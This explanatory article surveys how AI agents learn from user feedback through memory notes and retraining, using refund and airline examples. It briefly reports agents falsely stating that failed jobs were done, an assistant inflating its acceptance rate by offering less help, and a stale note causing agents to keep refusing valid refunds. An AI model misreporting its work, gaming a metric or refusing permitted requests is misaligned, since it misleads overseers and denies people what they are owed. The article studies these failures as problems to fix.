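Failures also go unmentioned in ordinary chats. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of the failures the models identified, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users sent only one message, so they had no chance to react, but the figure was still about half in longer conversations. A reader that ignores silence would learn nothing from most such failures, which is better than learning the wrong thing, but it would also receive few complaints to learn from.

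Asking people again once they know the outcome can help. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people chose products with help from one of two chatbots, both trained on feedback from simulated raters. One had been trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met their needs and 2.65 afterwards, and 64% regretted buying. The other had been trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its rating barely changed (3.69 before, 3.71 after), and only 23% of buyers had regrets.

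For an airline's agent, the later signal could be a customer who turns up for a flight that should have been cancelled, or who calls back to complain about the charge. Kongsilp suggests learning from such consequences, since returning an item shows that a customer was dissatisfied, even if they were polite at the time. But as with Cursor's longer tasks, this feedback may be about a version of the model that is no longer in use.

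### Correct lessons, mostly about flights

The true-outcome runs on τ²-bench learned only from real successes, yet the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13% and the smaller model's from 21% to 13%. Most of the loss was in telecom, where all six runs got worse and three ended at 3% or below.

About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, although the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks. The models succeeded more often at airline tasks, and only successes became lessons. This imbalance can reinforce itself. Suppose 10 customers a day want help with flights and 20 with retail orders. At the larger model's first test scores, it would complete 2.8 airline tasks and 2.2 retail tasks, so 56% of its lessons would concern airlines. At its final scores, it would complete 3.5 airline tasks and 1.2 retail tasks, and the airline share would be 74%.

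Researchers have found similar imbalances when models train on their own correct answers. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports that the hardest mathematics problems become under-represented in the training data, which limits further gains. Making more attempts at those problems improved the results. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports that rebalancing easy and hard examples also helped models that work with both images and text. A simple version for τ²-bench would accept no more airline lessons than retail ones, but there were so few retail successes that this would leave very little to learn from.

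Rebalancing the airline and retail lessons would not protect the model's performance on telecom, which appeared in neither the practice tasks nor the lessons. The nightly replay contained only recent lessons, so it couldn't help either. Keeping lessons in a memory store, without changing the weights, would avoid this kind of forgetting. If the weights do change, training needs some way to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

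*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested a way to reduce forgetting that requires no stored data. A tiny model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and another kind of arithmetic, one after the other. When it also trained on examples it had generated itself, it forgot none of the earlier tasks. In a separate test on ordinary text, training an adapter led to less learning and more forgetting than full training, so using an adapter does not by itself prevent forgetting.

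The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples, which is closer to what Kongsilp's models did each night. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' earlier abilities and taught the new task at least as well. The paper traced this advantage to on-policy data, which the model generates itself as it trains, and found that approximately on-policy data might be enough. A model that learns every night from the previous day's work already has approximately on-policy data, as long as new lessons arrive quickly enough to replace the old ones.

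## Agents that store users' corrections in memory

Some agents keep users' corrections as notes in memory instead of retraining, which avoids the forgetting that degraded Kongsilp's models. But an agent may fail to find a note, apply one to the wrong case, or keep following one that is no longer true.

### What the agent writes down

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this approach on 97 banking tasks from the same family of benchmarks as Kongsilp's airline and retail tasks. The agent serves a simulated customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. In earlier published tests, the best success rate was about 25%, and only about 40% when the models' instructions included the relevant documents.

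The researchers compared three conditions:

- Baseline: the agent can search the policy documents but remembers nothing from earlier conversations.
- Experience: after each conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded or failed.
- Instruction: after a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions.

In a real bank, a customer would provide the success signal by confirming that the problem is solved. The correct sequence might come from an employee who takes over a failed case.

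When a conversation ends, the agent writes a note with a rule of the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN do this". In the experience condition, after a failure it learns only that its actions were wrong, so it may write only a warning against repeating them. In the instruction condition, it copies the correct actions word for word, and the software rejects the note if a decisive detail such as a product name is missing. Each note also includes a question that a future agent might ask, to help searches find the note. A reminder at the start of each conversation prompts the agent to search its memory, but the agent must retrieve notes itself, choosing when to search and what to search for.

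### Results for Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5

Each condition began with an empty memory and ran every task four times, finishing the whole set before starting it again.

| Model | Condition | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Baseline | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Experience | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
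| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction | 39.7% | 62 |

With instruction, Mistral Large went from solving 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The baselines stayed flat, so the gains came from memory. They were modest given that the agents received the answer to each task they failed. Both models still failed more than half of the tasks in the fourth round. When Mistral Large solved a task with instruction, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time.

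Tablan and colleagues deny that the memory merely stores answers to repeated questions. They point out that the customer's wording varies and that each model benefited from the other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it could read Claude's notes, which is better than Claude did without any. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would also have helped a model reading the other's notes. The first round, when every task was new, is a better test of whether lessons carry over. By the later tasks, an agent's memory held notes from most of the others, but over the whole round it did about as well as an agent with no memory. The researchers suspect that the tasks have too little in common for one lesson to help with another.

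Every verdict and correction in the study was accurate, and the bank's policies stayed the same throughout, so the researchers did not test noisy feedback or changed rules. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used, and they leave the handling of noisy feedback to other features of that system.

Other experiments suggest how much damage a wrong note can do. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) selected retail tasks for which the agent's search returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. The agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs with the lesson, 55% without it and 65% with a corrected version.

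An agent that trusts only lessons that come up repeatedly can still learn wrong ones. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that learned from many separate tasks to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the real default was 5, so it stopped after the first page every time.

### A refund rule that goes out of date

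Suppose an online shop's agent refuses to refund a headset bought 20 days earlier. On 3 March, a supervisor tells it that customers can get refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the agent stores the rule. In April, a customer asks to return a jacket after 25 days. The agent finds the rule and correctly gives a refund.

The shop then cuts the period to 14 days for purchases made from 1 June. The old note can't cause a wrong refund until 16 June, when purchases made on 1 June are 15 days old. On 21 June the supervisor notices a wrong refund and corrects the agent again.

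Overwriting the old note would cause a new error, because a customer who bought a lamp on 25 May is still entitled to a refund on 21 June, 27 days later. The agent needs both rules and enough information to choose between them.

| | Old note | New note |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refund within 30 days | Refund within 14 days |
| Source | Supervisor, citing the refund policy | Supervisor, citing the revised policy |
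| Date recorded | 3 March | 21 June |
| Purchases covered | Up to 31 May | From 1 June |
| Scope | Online shop | Online shop |
| Status | Replaced for new purchases | Current |

The source lets the agent distinguish a supervisor's correction from a customer's claim, and shows where to check the rule. The date recorded shows when the agent learned the rule, and the purchase dates show when it applies. Staff need both to find the customers who received wrong refunds between 16 and 21 June. The scope keeps the agent from applying the change to the company's physical shops, which may still allow 30 days.

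The system must also recognise that the two notes concern the same rule, which can be difficult. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of 468 facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and asked for the current one. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new versions match the question about equally well. Choosing the newer of the top two results raised the share of correct answers to 92.5%, but left the old version in the text given to the model. Overwriting notes that named the same subject raised the share to 97.2%, but it fell to 16.9% when later notes used only a short form of the name. A supervisor who writes "two weeks max on returns now" creates the same problem, because the old note mentions neither returns nor weeks.

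The agent also needs to replace conclusions it drew from the old rule. For example, it might have noted in May that Father's Day gifts can be returned until mid-July. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that after a fact was corrected, answers were 90.7% accurate if an outdated conclusion remained in memory and 99.6% accurate if it was removed.

### Getting an agent to doubt its notes

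Even a well-labelled note can mislead an agent that doesn't check it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as setting the priority of a task, then changed the software without warning. In one version of the test, a user had explained earlier that priority 4 was the highest, but after the change it was the lowest. The documentation gave only the range, 1 to 4. Across four changes of this kind, agents succeeded every time while their experience was valid and 23% of the time once it was out of date, compared with 63% for agents with no experience.

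Even when the documentation contained the answer, experienced agents rarely checked it, and most still failed. In 347 of 348 failed runs, they reported that the job was done. Announcing the update and adding version numbers raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to inspect the result of each action and fix any mismatch raised success to 91%, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

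The refund agent would therefore have to open the policy page before using its note. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes such a system. Each note about a software project cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent has instructions to check those lines before relying on the note. GitHub planted false notes with irrelevant or non-existent citations, and reports that agents consistently detected and corrected them. In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Merged code, like the edits that Cursor's users kept, may still contain bugs. As a further precaution, notes expire after 28 days, according to *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* (GitHub, 2026).

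Many personal corrections aren't recorded in any document. If a meeting moves, perhaps only the user knows. Minji Park, a doctoral student at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, argues in an interview with AIhub (Smith, 2026) that the person who knows about the change should be able to edit the assistant's memory directly. In 44 cases, *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) compared leaving an outdated entry out of one prompt with retracting it from memory. Both worked equally well on that turn, but on the next turn the omitted entry came back in 31 cases and the retracted entry in none. This follows from the design, since omitting an entry leaves the stored memory unchanged, but it explains why an assistant can accept a correction and then repeat the mistake.

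Retracted entries stay available for questions about the past, such as what the refund period was in May. The full design gives each entry a time, a source and a status, but the tested version doesn't save the source yet. Park acknowledges that the test included no live users, who also make mistakes.

### Do current memory systems learn from feedback?

*MemoryBench*, by Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025), tests whether memory systems improve as feedback accumulates. The benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, combines 11 datasets of legal, academic and general tasks in two languages. A language model simulates the user and comments on answers to practice tasks. The memory system stores these conversations, and the researchers then test it on new tasks.

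One study compared three specialised memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with plain retrieval, which stores past conversations unchanged and searches them. Most systems with memory did better than the same model without it. But none of the specialised systems consistently beat plain retrieval, and on tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model with no memory did best. Performance fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds per case to update its memory, and Mem0 was too slow to finish some tests.

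Ai and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems treat everything as a fact to remember, like "the user lives in Leeds". The systems do poorly with lessons about how to do a task, such as "the last summary was too vague". Earlier tests had mostly consisted of short questions about long conversations, and on a dataset of that type the specialised systems did beat simple keyword retrieval.

In the main experiments, the feedback was on answers the underlying model gave without memory, so these results don't show how a system would learn from its own mistakes. The simulated users also had access to reference answers or grading criteria, which real users lack. *TellOnce* (2026) compared another simulated user with five real researchers who corrected coding agents. The simulator identified 95% of the occasions for a correction, but its comments captured the researchers' preference in only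 67% of them.

### Moving lessons into the weights

Notes take up space in the prompt, and a model can make use of only so many. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research therefore use notes as a temporary stage. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts tasks and receives written feedback, such as a message that it has hit a wall.
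2. It reviews its attempts and writes down general lessons.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves without the lessons as it would with them. This is self-distillation, with a list of lessons in place of a user's follow-up message.
4. The updated model goes back into use and collects new experience.

The tests used two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a model with four billion weights solved 7.5% of puzzles at first. Putting its lessons in the prompt raised this to 18.2%, and training them into the weights raised it to 21.4%. Extracting lessons mattered, because training on raw records of past games raised the rate to only 7.8%.

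In the other game, Frozen Lake, a smaller model reached 31.1% after training on its own lessons but 22.7% with a larger model's lessons. Mistral Large, however, did better with Claude's notes than with its own. Claude's notes included many verified answers, while the game lessons were strategies that a small model may have been unable to carry out.

Success rates continued to rise in later rounds, and the model's score on a general test of following instructions stayed close to its original level. This is encouraging evidence that the model forgot little, but it comes from one general test and a few rounds. The feedback came from the games rather than from users, and it was always correct about the result of a move. Dong and colleagues did not test how well the method works when users are mistaken or when lessons later become false.

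### Choosing between memory and retraining

A refund period is better stored in memory than trained into a shared model. Staff can read the note, see who added it and end it on the day the policy changes. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) explains that the owners of a software project can review and delete its notes at any time. Access is also easy to limit. Copilot can use its notes about a project only for work on that project, and only for people with permission to read the project. Retraining a shared model offers neither control.

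The main weakness of memory is that a lesson has no effect unless the agent retrieves it and applies it properly. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent asked to check the statistics in a research paper. It retrieved a successful earlier case about the same paper, but that case concerned how the paper's data matched its code. The agent followed the earlier case and skipped most of the calculations. Such mismatches become more likely as notes accumulate, and *LifeMem* (2026) reports that cluttered memories led agents to retrieve irrelevant experience.

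Lessons in memory also generalise slowly, as the first round of the banking test suggests. Retraining suits lessons that apply widely and rarely change. The shop could train its agent to check the purchase date before discussing any refund, while keeping the number of days in memory. It could also wait a few months before training on a lesson, to see whether later corrections contradict it, since a note in memory is much easier to discard than a trained behaviour.

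### When the assistant stays silent

Memory and retraining both depend on feedback, and users can give feedback only on what an assistant does. They can reject a poor suggestion, but if the assistant stays silent, it doesn't find out whether they needed help. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this gap selective feedback in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help without being asked.

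Suppose users would welcome help at 200 of 1,000 moments. An assistant offers help 100 times, and users accept 80 times. Its acceptance rate is 80%, but its data doesn't show the 120 opportunities it missed. If it learns to drop its more doubtful offers, it might make 50 offers and have 45 accepted. Its acceptance rate would rise to 90%, but it would help 45 times instead of 80.

The assistant could estimate how many opportunities to help it misses by offering help at a random 5% of the moments when it would otherwise stay silent. In the original example, that is 45 of 900 moments, and users would accept about 6 times. Because the assistant samples one in 20 of these moments, 6 acceptances suggest about 120 missed opportunities. The other 39 offers would be unwanted interruptions. Tang and colleagues recommend such trials only where they are safe and ethical.

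*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) used random trials in simulated refund decisions, with only about half of the outcomes reported back. When the agent's stored estimates were out of date, learning from these outcomes reduced the cost of its mistakes by 38.5%. When the estimates were already right, the same feedback made its decisions slightly worse.

An outdated restriction in an agent's memory can go uncorrected indefinitely. If a shop extends its refund period to 60 days, an agent with a stored note that says 14 days will keep refusing refunds on day 40. Many customers won't know about the change, so they will accept the refusal and won't correct the agent. A note that is too generous is easier to catch because accounts staff see the payments. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for robots, deletes a remembered approval when a person rejects the same action in the same circumstances.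 A remembered rejection is harder to correct this way because the robot stops trying the action, so nobody gets a chance to approve it. An expiry date makes the agent recheck such a note even when nobody has complained.
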